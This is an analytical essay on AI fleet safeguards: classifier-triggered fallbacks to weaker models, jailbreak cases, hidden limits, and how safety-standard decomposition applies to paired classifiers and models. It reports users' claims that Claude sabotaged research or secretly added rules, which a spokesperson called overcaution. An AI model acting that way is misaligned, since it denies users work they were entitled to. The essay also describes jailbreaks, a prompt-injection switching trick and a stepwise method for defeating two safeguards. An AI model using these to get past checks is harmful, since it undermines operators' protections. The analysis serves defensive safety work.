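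Most safeguards lower p, the chance that a model fails on a dangerous request. This one lowers h, the harm that a failure does, much as a factory might replace a toxic solvent with a milder one. Moving a request from a strong model to a weak one reduces the expected harm if

p_weak / p_strong < h_strong / h_weak.

If a weaker model complies with risky requests three times as often as a stronger one, it is safer only if each of its failures does less than a third as much harm. This is plausible for an attack on a well-defended company, because the weaker model's attack may not work, but it is false for other hazards.

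### What happens to a flagged request

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is the main example. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The same went for suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how the switch works in the company's apps:

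1. Classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. They can also stop an answer that has already begun.
2. If a classifier flags the exchange, the service runs the same request again on an Opus model, in the same conversation.
3. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The Opus model has safeguards of its own and may block the request too.
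5. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the flagged message is still there, Fable's classifiers may flag it again.

Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. Switching is off for API developers unless they set it up.

Running a large classifier on every message would be slow and expensive. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5, a later model with a similar fallback, screens messages in two stages. A small probe reads the model's internal activations on every request, and a second model checks only the exchanges the probe flags.

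Anthropic also charges for some refusals, even when the classifier blocks the request before the model has written anything. The charge applies to biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where the company says its classifiers produce the fewest false positives. It is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Attackers who use a script to try thousands of wordings now have to pay for those refusals, although the expense will matter little to a well-funded attacker.

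How much this arrangement reduces risk depends on both models. If the classifiers miss a share m of dangerous requests, the expected harm per dangerous request is

m × p_strong × h_strong + (1 − m) × p_weak × h_weak.

Suppose both models fail on 5% of dangerous requests, and a failure does 20 units of harm with the strong model and 1 with the weak one. If the strong model handles every dangerous request, the expected harm per request is 1.0. Classifiers that send dangerous requests to the weak model but miss 10% of them reduce this to 0.145, about two thirds of which comes from the missed requests. If the classifiers miss only 1%, the expected harm is 0.06, and more than four fifths of it comes from the weak model. So as the classifiers improve, overall safety depends more on the weak model.

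Refusing every flagged request would remove that second term. Anthropic's reason for answering is that most flagged requests are harmless. At launch, it said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. If 5% of sessions were flagged and one in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), at least 98% of flagged sessions would be harmless, even if the classifiers caught every dangerous one. An answer from Opus is more useful to the people in those harmless sessions than a refusal.

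The average also doesn't show how unevenly fallbacks affect users. Someone who uses Fable to plan holidays may never see one, while Anthropic tells people doing even routine security work to expect a lot of them.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers flag requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls a safety margin. The classifiers are meant to catch clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities that could serve attack or defence. The margin also covers requests that look benign but carry a small chance of harm. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

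A wide margin catches more dangerous requests and gives the operator some room for error when people attack the classifiers. A minor jailbreak may unlock only part of the margin, where the answers do little harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. No margin helps much against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

There is fairly good evidence that Fable's classifiers were hard to bypass. Anthropic reported at launch that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. One outside partner sent Fable harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and found that it complied with none of them.

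The launch post also has a chart in which the classifiers stop Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. For that test, Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. The chart therefore doesn't show how Opus 4.8 would have handled the tasks, even though such requests from most users would go to it. CyberScoop pointed out that a Fable user who gets cybersecurity answers from Opus 4.8 still has access to impressive, though not unique, capabilities. It also quoted the Opus 4.8 system card, which describes the model as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview", the first of Anthropic's models in Fable's class.

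In biology, the margin was at first so wide that almost every question fell back to a less capable model. Anthropic had some reason for this. In one test, its Mythos-class models, with no training for the task, beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic also believed that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that a skilled person would disguise the work as ordinary research.

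In August 2026, Anthropic changed its biology classifier so that fewer requests would fall back from Fable 5 to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable now handles most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

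An 85% cut means that for every 100 biology requests that used to fall back, about 15 still do. Whether the other 85 were all harmless matters more for safety. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give the share of dangerous requests it misses, which is m in the formula above. If m rose from 1% to 2%, the expected harm in the example would rise by about 16%, and a count of fallbacks would not show that increase.

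### Which model is weak enough?

The fallback model now depends on both the topic and the model the user picked. "Frontier AI development" in the table covers a narrow set of engineering tasks, such as writing kernels (the low-level code that runs AI calculations on certain chips).

| Model the user picked | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 (as for most biology) | Hidden limits, no fallback |
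| Fable 5 and 5.1, later rules | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

Anthropic considers Opus 5 too capable to answer requests for exploits or penetration tests, so those go to Opus 4.8. In biology, however, the company considers Opus 5 safe enough to take over requests from Fable and Opus 5.5. Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, but according to Anthropic it can't match Fable 5 on long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Its biology safeguards remain similar to those of Opus 4.8, whereas Opus 5.5 improved enough in biology to need classifiers like Fable's.

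This is sensible, and it fits the earlier finding that no single ranking of models works for every hazard. But the "less capable" model can become more capable over time. In June, Fable's biology requests went to Opus 4.8, and by August they went to Opus 5, which is better at biology. If each new flagship falls back to the previous one, the fallback model's capability rises with every generation, and so does h_weak. The fallback model has to be weak enough for the hazard in absolute terms, and being much weaker than the flagship doesn't guarantee that.

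The rules for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, are less certain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between Fable and Mythos as before, but the help page that lists the fallback models covers only Fable 5 and 5.1. Fable 5.2 probably still has a fallback, though it may fall back to different models.

For AI research, Anthropic did change its approach in 5.2. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus as saying that, during training, the company limited some of the model's AI research skills, such as kernel work, to about the level of Opus 5.5. This lowers h without sending the request to another model, and a jailbreak that fools a classifier can't restore a skill the model never learned. But the training affects every user, so the vetted users of Mythos 5.2 presumably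 have the same limit. It's unclear whether Fable 5.2 also has a classifier for this work, because Opus 5.5, the model Arbus compares it to, hands such requests to Opus 5.

### OpenAI lets the user decide

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models handled risky cybersecurity and biology requests differently. According to OpenAI's help page, written before the models reached ChatGPT, Sol and Terra could pause for an additional automated check. If the answer passed, it continued. Otherwise, the user saw a message that the content couldn't be shown. An account with many risky requests could face the check on every request for a while, even unrelated ones.

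While the check ran, the user might see an offer to retry with Luna, a faster model that didn't have the additional check. OpenAI said that its usage policies and other safeguards still applied and that it would not switch models silently.

Both companies rely on the weaker model to do less harm. Anthropic's classifier flags a request before Opus gets it, but OpenAI gave users under suspicion a button that lets them move their requests to the less protected path before the check finishes.

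Sending a risky request to a less capable model can still be safe, but the comparison should include each model's safeguards. In OpenAI's August tests on non-violent crime, which left out the surrounding safeguards, Sol failed 0.3% of the time and Luna 1.0%. At those rates, Luna is safer if its average failure does less than 30% of the harm of Sol's. If the additional check stops nine out of ten of Sol's failures, Sol's rate falls to 0.03%, and Luna is safer only if its average failure does less than 3% of the harm of Sol's. The rates for cyberattacks and biology may be quite different, and OpenAI would need to know them to show that the retry button doesn't add risk.

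The page covers only GPT-5.6. GPT-6 also has Sol and Luna models, but OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.6 don't show whether a flagged GPT-6 Sol user gets the same offer.

### The June 2026 suspension

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government put export controls on it and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

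Researchers at Amazon reported that they had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

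Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak of Fable had added no real risk, because an attacker could have found the same vulnerabilities with Opus 4.8 and got the exploit demonstration even from Haiku. The company described the work as routine defence and the jailbreak as minor, reaching only into the safety margin. If Anthropic is right, the government took a widely used product away from everyone for almost no benefit.

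The same test results could also mean that weaker models with lighter safeguards already posed this risk and nobody had acted on it. If the output was dangerous enough to justify export controls, it was just as dangerous coming from Opus 4.8.

The second reading is a problem for the fallback. On launch day, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. By the end of the month, Anthropic had shown that Opus 4.8 could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do. The new classifier sends such requests to Opus 4.8, so the 99% measures how well the classifier recognises the technique, and what an attacker can get from Anthropic's fleet may hardly have changed. Opus has its own safeguards, which might stop some of these requests, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they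 were on during the comparison.

The first reading seems right about this jailbreak, with some reservations. Anthropic ran the comparison itself while its main product was off the market, and the comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in one report and a single exploit. Two models that can both find the same flaw may still differ greatly in how fast they work, how often they succeed and how many targets they can handle, and Fable's advantage should be largest on long, complex tasks. The government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong, though this also comes from Anthropic's account.

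It makes sense to judge the release of one more model by what it adds to what people can already get. But when an operator decides whether a fleet meets a safety goal, it has to count all the harm the fleet can do, including harm that a competitor's model could also do, just as a chemical plant's required safety integrity level (SIL) isn't lowered because the plant next door stores the same gas.

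After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion counts weaker AI models among the existing tools. This helps in deciding which report to deal with first. If the scale were used to limit acceptable risk, the limit would loosen without anyone changing it, because the same exploit would score lower each year as weaker models improved, even though it would do just as much damage.

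### Harms that don't need a capable model

Capability matching assumes that h rises with capability. Explicit sexual content is a counterexample, because almost any language model can write it. If h is the same for both models, the inequality at the start of this section reduces to p_weak < p_strong, and sending the request to the weaker model helps only if that model refuses more often.

Older models may refuse less. In August 2026, TechCrunch asked Claude Opus 4.6 directly for explicit content ten times, and the model complied every time. The details come from DoNews' *Claude Opus 4.6 被曝易遭越狱生成露骨色情内容*, an AI-written news brief, so they deserve some caution. An anonymous British researcher had found a jailbreak that used multi-turn role play and psychological pressure, such as accusing the model of a double standard about gender. It worked on Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, but Opus 4.7 and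 Opus 5 resisted it.

Anthropic and cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock were still selling access to the vulnerable models. Anthropic acknowledged the problem, called it a low-harm jailbreak, and said it was working on it with each new version. That label gives a customer with under-age users no reason to keep Opus 4.6 in its fleet, though it may be fair for one explicit story.

Opus 4.6 is far more capable than Haiku 4.5, but both failed. Opus 4.7, only one version newer than Opus 4.6, did not. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the small Luna did better than Sol on sexual content and gore. For hazards like these, neither higher nor lower capability reliably predicts safety, so the operator has to measure p for each model.

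A more capable model is probably better for a person in crisis, because a good answer requires noticing an indirect hint, remembering what the person said earlier and judging what to say next. In 2025, ChatGPT's router sent people in distress to models designed for them, while Anthropic's fallback sends flagged requests to a less capable model. One fleet can use both rules, but some messages fall under both. For example, a question about the lethal dose of a medicine is a toxicology question, but the person asking may be thinking of taking that dose. If the biology classifier flags the question, the person gets a less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless they switch back. The August update should have made this rarer. An operator could also check for signs of distress first and let that result override the biology rule.

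The switch can also cause trouble in a harmless conversation. When Opus 5 hands a cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, the user gets a model that is less resistant to prompt injection. In the results that Schneier quoted, attackers succeeded nearly three times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. And because the classifiers check everything the model reads, a web page can trigger the switch. An attacker could create a page with text that looks like a request for an exploit, wait for the weaker model to take over, and aim the real attack at that model. This is speculative, but an operator could test it with little effort.

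The weaker model also receives the earlier conversation, which can give it part of the stronger model's ability, as the handover experiments showed. Its h may therefore be higher in the middle of a task than in a test on fresh requests.

### Hidden limits on AI research

In its launch post for Fable, Anthropic listed three areas with classifiers and promised to tell users about every fallback. The system card described a fourth area, requests to develop frontier AI models. In a passage Pearl quotes, it stated that the safeguards for this area "will not be visible to the user." Fable would keep answering, but less well. To weaken the answers, Anthropic could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activations with steering vectors, or apply a small amount of extra training.

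AI researchers were furious. Critics also saw the policy as anticompetitive, since the people affected were trying to build or improve their own models. By 10 June, the day after launch, Goldman (2026) had reported in Fortune that Anthropic had walked it back. The company told WIRED it would make the limits visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Such requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model.

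A hidden limit and a visible fallback both give the user a weaker answer. The hidden limit may even be better at stopping an attacker, who gets no signal to try another wording. But without a notice, an honest user doesn't know to ask elsewhere or check the work, and may spend a week building on code that the service has quietly made worse. IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction by crediting a design for failures that the system detects.

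Hidden limits also make later explanations harder to believe. In late November, Pietro Schirano, who has worked for Anthropic as a contractor, complained that Claude sabotaged machine learning research "at every stage". Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating company, said that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had undermined a model that estimated IQ. Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage anything or that the company degraded its answers on AI research at the time of use. He said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude follows too rigidly the rules it makes for itself during long tasks.

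These complaints are social media posts, and ordinary mistakes could explain them. But many users evidently found deliberate sabotage plausible, and some were sharing screenshots of the old Fable 5 system card. Schirano had also built a tool that sent his Claude work to OpenAI's Astra and Google's Neon. If people with dangerous projects do the same, none of the fleet's safeguards will cover their requests.

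### Which model did the test measure?

Fallbacks also make models harder to evaluate. Suppose Fable would answer 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly and Opus 70%, and 30% of the questions trigger a fallback. The measured score would be 84%, which is neither model's own score. A biology benchmark run through Fable's apps in June would mostly have measured Opus 4.8.

Labels in the apps let a careful tester tell the two models' answers apart. On the API, a flagged request by default returns a success status code and a stop reason that marks the block. A test script that ignores the stop reason may record the block as a wrong answer in a capability test or a safe refusal in a misuse test. Recording a safe refusal would be misleading because an app user would have received an answer from Opus.

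The hidden limits had no label, so a tester who asked Fable 5 to write kernels might have recorded a low score and concluded that the model was bad at them. That undermines capability matching, because an operator who rents the model needs to know what it can do before choosing its safeguards. A capability test needs the model with its limits off, as in Mythos, while a misuse test needs the setup that users get, with the classifiers and fallback on, plus a record of which model wrote each answer.

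## When can two weaker safeguards stand in for one strong one?

A harmful request to Claude Fable 5 has to get past the classifiers and then past the model's own training to refuse. Decomposition allows two mediocre safeguards like these to count together as one good one, but only under strict conditions that most models in a fleet don't meet.

### The rule for cars

ISO 26262 permits the splits below, which the blog post *Functional Safety Decomposition* lists in full. QM means ordinary quality management, with no safety level.

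| Level of the safety goal | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in parentheses is the level of the original goal, so B(D) marks a part that engineers develop to ASIL B to help meet an ASIL D goal. Engineers still integrate the parts and test them together at the original level. They must also validate the parts' independence at that level, according to *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système* (Quéré and Baufreton, 2017), a comparison of safety standards across industries. The numerical targets for hardware failures also stay the same.

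If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the levels in every permitted pair add up to the level of the goal. Engineers can also split a part again, such as B(D) into A(D) + A(D), so four independent ASIL A parts can in principle meet an ASIL D goal.

*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) sets out the main conditions. Each part must be able to achieve the safety goal alone, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. Otherwise, both parts keep the goal's full level. Favaro and Piovesan add that both parts must lead to the same safe state, such as "motor off".

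In the motor example, the engineers add a check that blocks the motor above a certain speed. Running the check on the same processor as the main software is a poor basis for decomposition, because the two would share an operating system, memory and arithmetic unit. So the engineers move the check to a small programmable chip with its own clock and power supply, which costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. The chip is then assigned ASIL D(D), and the main software drops to QM(D).

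Splitting the goal into B and B would need two full processors running differently designed software, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive. The goal can also be split into C and A, with the A on the chip. A project might use this seemingly backward split if the chip is an old design that it has to reuse.

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the situations in which architects use decomposition. An element may be too complex or too expensive to develop to a high safety level, or its makers may not have followed ISO 26262. A rented language model fits all of these descriptions, so decomposition clearly appeals to fleet operators.

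### Stricter rules for plants and aircraft

IEC 61508 gives each element a systematic capability from 1 to 4, which rates confidence that its design is free enough of built-in faults for the safety integrity level of the same number. Two elements of capability N together count as capability N + 1 if they are sufficiently independent. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) explains that the lowest capability in the group sets N, and that combining elements adds at most one level, however many there are.

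Redundancy can raise the rating by more than that for random hardware failures. In one of Reeve's examples, three redundant elements satisfy the hardware rules for SIL 4, but the lowest systematic capability among them is 2. The group's systematic capability is therefore only 3, and because the lower result applies, the group is limited to SIL 3.

Aircraft makers start from what ARP4754A, the aviation guideline, calls a functional failure set: a smallest combination of failures that is enough to bring the system down. Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, number the levels from 0 for E to 4 for A. If the system failure calls for level k, the designers have two options:

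- One member of the set gets at least k, and the others at least k − 2.
- Two members get at least k − 1, and any others at least k − 2.

Under ARP4754A, which ARP4754B replaced in December 2023, a part that is the only member of its set keeps the full level. For a catastrophic failure with two parts in the set, one part can have level A and the other level C, or both can have level B. Sorokos and colleagues use invented development costs of 50 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C, so the first option costs 70 and the second costs 80.

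The table shows the result of applying each rule to the same elements. The numbers on the three scales aren't equivalent, so only the pattern can be compared.

| Standard | Two elements at 2 | One at 3, one at 1 | Four at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| IEC 61508 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ARP4754A | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Under IEC 61508, pairing a strong element with a weak one adds nothing, because the strong element already has a capability of 3 on its own. Aviation also sets a minimum for the partner, which must be at least level C if the other part is level A. ISO 26262 allows an ASIL D part to be paired with a part that has no safety level.

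The differences are partly due to the severity of the hazards, which is how Sorokos and colleagues explain aviation's stricter rules. The kind of redundancy also matters. Favaro and Piovesan point out that a car has one battery and one fuel pump, so its redundancy nearly always comes from different parts serving the same goal. They associate IEC 61508 with duplicate hardware, and duplicates share every design fault.

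Cars can also usually stop. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes the standard's tacit assumption that a function is safe once it is off. Under that assumption, a cheap chip that can only switch things off is useful as a second safeguard. An aircraft in flight has fewer functions that can safely be switched off. These reasons explain why one rule is stricter than another, but not why the credit should be exactly one level or two.

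Other industries are even more cautious. In Quéré and Baufreton's comparison, carmakers may decompose a safety requirement at any stage of the design, while aircraft makers may do so only once, at system level. The railway and space standards give no guidance on decomposition, and the nuclear standards don't address it.

### Do the levels really add up?

Integrity levels mostly concern systematic failures, which have no agreed rate. Adding levels would make sense if each level were instead a power of ten in failure probability, because multiplying two independent probabilities adds their exponents. For example, two independent parts that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together once in 10,000.

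IEC 61508's rule for combining elements does not follow from multiplying their failure probabilities. If two independent elements each fail on one demand in 200, which is in the SIL 2 band, both would fail on one demand in 40,000, which is in the SIL 4 band, but the rule rates the pair at SIL 3.

In *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ricque (2013) objected that the rule counts the same redundancy twice. A SIL 3 function often already needs two devices to guard against random hardware failures. Designers used to choose two devices of capability 3. With the N + 1 rule, two of capability 2 are enough, so Ricque asked why anyone would still buy the better ones, and suggested making diversity mandatory. Kenexis, a supplier of process safety software, doubts that even using different devices makes systematic failures unlikely.

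The usual reply is that a level is a measure of how much confidence the development process deserves, and a second independent part is a reason to demand less of the first, so nobody is multiplying probabilities. Favaro and Piovesan accordingly call decomposition a qualitative concept. Airbus argued similarly in a consultation by EASA, the European aviation regulator, that assigning an assurance level "is not a Safety Objective" in itself, but agreed that designers can take credit for a system's architecture.

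This answers the criticism that the mathematics is bad, but the rules still depend on engineering judgement, which comes from decades of building brakes and shutdown valves. There is no comparable record for language models, so an operator that adopts the rule for them doesn't have that kind of experience to support it.

### Safeguards in sequence, models as alternatives

Decomposition applies where every safeguard has to fail before harm occurs. A model followed by a classifier has this structure:

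request → model → classifier → user

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifier misses it. The models in a fleet are arranged differently:

request → router → strong model → user  
request → router → weak model → user

Each request takes one of these two routes, and harm occurs if the model on that route fails. The strong model never sees what the weak one is answering, so it can't make up for the weak one's mistakes. In aviation terms, a model that answers users unchecked is the only member of its failure set and keeps the full level. **A strong model in the fleet earns a weak one no credit.**

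Multiplying the failure rates of two models that a user can choose between makes them look much safer than they are. For the GPT-5 launch rates of 6.6% and 0.5%, the product is 0.033%, about a fifteenth of the better model's failure rate alone. But a user who can send a request to both models succeeds if either one fails, which happens at least 6.6% of the time.

An operator can run two models in sequence, instead of as alternatives, by having the strong model read the weak model's answers and block the bad ones. The strong model then counts toward the safety requirement for those answers, but it has to run on every request, which loses much of the saving that justified the fleet. A small classifier is cheaper, and the same one can be paired with every model.

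Two safeguards in a row can't always stand in for one strong one. In two-stage screening, as for Claude Opus 5 and for biology requests to gpt-5-thinking, the second stage checks only what the first one flags, so a request gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently misses 2% of the requests it should catch, the pair misses about 4%. Using two stages saves computing time, but they count as one safeguard when a safety requirement is divided among several. The model's own refusals can then back up that safeguard.

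The condition about the safe state excludes other pairs. If a classifier blocks a request for an exploit, nobody gets the exploit, but if Fable's classifier routes that request to Opus 4.8, the result is safe only if Opus 4.8 and its safeguards can handle the hazard without help from Fable. For a person in crisis, a blocked answer may itself be harmful, so a classifier that can only block can't meet the safety goal in that case by itself.

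Safeguards against different hazards can't substitute for each other, so each must meet the full level required for its own hazard. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that a filter on a robot's movements can't detect when the context makes handing someone a knife dangerous, while a system that reasons about context is too slow to prevent a collision. The robot therefore needs both at full strength. The same applies to a biology classifier and a cybersecurity classifier.

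### Two safeguards that each fail 2% of the time

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of harmful requests and a model complies with 2% of them. If the failures are independent, both fail on

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 0.04% of harmful requests. Out of a million, the classifier misses 20,000, and the model complies with 400 of those. Read as failure probabilities, each safeguard is in the SIL 1 band and the pair is in the SIL 3 band.

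If the two safeguards don't fail independently, the pair's failure rate is 0.02 × c, where c is the model's compliance rate on the requests the classifier misses, rather than the model's overall 2%. If the model complies with everything the classifier misses, c is 100% and the pair is no better than the classifier alone. The pair's failure rate could therefore be 0.04% or 2% with the same test results for each safeguard.

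Even if the two safeguards share no code, c can be high because the same requests are hard for both. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are crude, and both safeguards always stop them. The other 10% are cleverly disguised, and each safeguard fails on 20% of those, independently of the other. Each still has an overall failure rate of 2%, but both fail on 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%, of harmful requests. That is ten times the 0.04% expected if their failures were independent across all harmful requests.

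IEC 61508's single extra level is a safer assumption here than multiplying the failure rates. Two SIL 1 safeguards would count as SIL 2, which allows a failure rate of up to 1%, so in this example the claim holds as long as c is below 50%. But if each safeguard failed on 10% of harmful requests, the worst that SIL 1 allows, the same claim would require the safeguards to fail fully independently.

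Attackers can also attack the safeguards one at a time. Someone guessing at random would need about 2,500 attempts to get past both. But if the service reveals which safeguard stopped a request, as Fable's fallback notice does, an attacker can first find a disguise that gets past the classifier, which takes about 50 attempts, and then keep that disguise while varying the rest of the request until the model complies. The second step might take another 50 attempts, for a total of about 100. This won't always work, because changing the request may cause the classifier to catch it again.

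### What would show independence?

The direct way to measure c is to run both safeguards on the same harmful requests, with the classifier recording its verdicts instead of blocking anything. Testing the safeguards separately can't reveal c, however large the tests are. In a sample of 10,000 harmful requests, the classifier would miss about 200, and the model would comply with about four of those if the safeguards failed independently. If the model complied with 40 of the 200 instead, c would be 20% and the pair would fail ten times as often as it would under independence.

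Even if the test produces the predicted four failures in 200, a tester can be 95% confident only that c is below about 4.5%, which puts the pair's failure rate below about 0.09%. The sample would also need to include attacks designed to beat both safeguards together.

Engineers also check whether the safeguards share origins. IEC 61508's suggestions, which Kenexis quotes, include using different approaches and technologies and avoiding common parts, services and procedures. Under aviation's rules, engineers look for shared requirements and development processes. A model and its classifier often lack this independence. The same company may build both from one base model, write one policy for both, and test both with the same attacks. If the policy omits a dangerous technique, neither safeguard will have learned to stop it.

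Kim and colleagues accept that independence is hard to ensure when a robot's safeguard and the system it guards are both foundation models (large models trained on broad data), and they call for ways to measure the dependence. Buying the classifier from another company would remove some shared causes of failure, but it wouldn't make disguised requests easier to recognise.

Independence is easiest to argue when one of the safeguards isn't a trained model. A fixed permission rule that stops an agent from deleting a database plays the same role as the chip in the motor example. The rule meets the whole requirement, so the model can drop to QM, at least for that hazard. But this is the D and QM row of the table, which still relies on one strong safeguard.

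### Attempts to apply decomposition to AI

The Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, a web page that adapts the car safety rules to AI, proposes splitting a critical decision between a trained model and a rule-based check, each at the equivalent of ASIL B. Both must approve the output. The structure is right, and the page acknowledges threats to independence in AI, including shared training data and inputs that fool both parts.

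Its arithmetic is less reliable. It justifies B + B = D by multiplying two failure rates of one in 10,000 to get one in 100 million, but its own table puts ASIL B at one in 10 million. It also allows ASIL C to be split into A + A, which ISO 26262 does not.

In the page's worked example, emergency braking, the safety goal is that the brakes must engage when needed. A camera system detects obstacles and a lidar system, which measures distance with laser light, confirms them, each at ASIL B. If the car brakes only after confirmation, a miss by either system violates the goal, so both should have kept ASIL D. The same arrangement would be fine for preventing *unwanted* braking. A chat service that blocks an answer only when two classifiers agree makes the same mistake.

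*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building decomposition into a single model. Separate branches process camera and lidar data and feed a shared internal representation, so that one branch can carry on if the other's sensor fails. This could well help with a dirty camera lens. But both branches feed the same transformer, the part of the network that combines the data, and a fault there could violate the safety goal whatever the branches do. By the ordinary rule of inheritance, the transformer therefore keeps the full safety level. The paper describes a concept without experiments and leaves it to future work to verify that the branches' representations are independent.

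A perception system can misjudge a scene even when no part of the system has broken, because the technology isn't good enough. Sari and Reuss therefore extend the search for common causes of failure from faults to these shortcomings. Language models have the same problem, so for a classifier and a model, the search would include looking for requests that neither understands.

The Delegation Risk Framework advises assuming that independence is imperfect and adding a margin. This advice is sound, but the size of the margin depends on c, which an operator can find only by measuring how often the safeguards fail together.

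## How often do models and safeguards fail together?

A chemical plant may fit two shutdown valves on one pipe to stop a leak, but sand in the pipe can jam both. An operator that pairs a classifier with a model has the same problem, because a single cause can make both fail. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for these shared failures and some field data to go with it.

### Common causes and the beta factor

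In a common-cause failure, several parts fail because of one shared cause. In a cascading failure, one part's failure causes the next to fail, as when a burst pipe floods the room with the backup pump.

SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a Norwegian study of oil and gas equipment, divides a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. For example, if one technician follows a faulty procedure to calibrate every level sensor on a tank, all the sensors will be wrong together. The faulty procedure is the root cause, and the shared technician is the coupling factor. In a fleet, the root cause might be a new way to disguise a harmful request, and the coupling factor might be that the model and the classifier learned from the same collection of older disguises. An operator can reduce the coupling, even though it can't stop people from inventing disguises.

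The beta-factor model assumes that a share b of each part's failures has a cause that also takes down its partner, and that the rest are independent. If two safeguards each fail with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

(1 − b)²p² + bp

The first term covers coincidences and the second covers shared causes. With p = 2% and b = 10%, the result is

0.81 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0023

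or 0.23%. This is almost six times the 0.04% expected from independent safeguards, and shared causes account for 86% of it. The table keeps p at 2% and varies b.

| Share of failures with a shared cause (b) | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| 20% | 0.43% | 0.40% |

At b = 10%, a third safeguard is nearly useless because, in this model, a shared cause disables all three. Halving p to 1% helps more, but it only cuts the rate for two safeguards by about half, to 0.11%. If the safeguards were independent, it would cut the rate by a factor of four. Once shared causes dominate, reducing b is usually the best use of effort.

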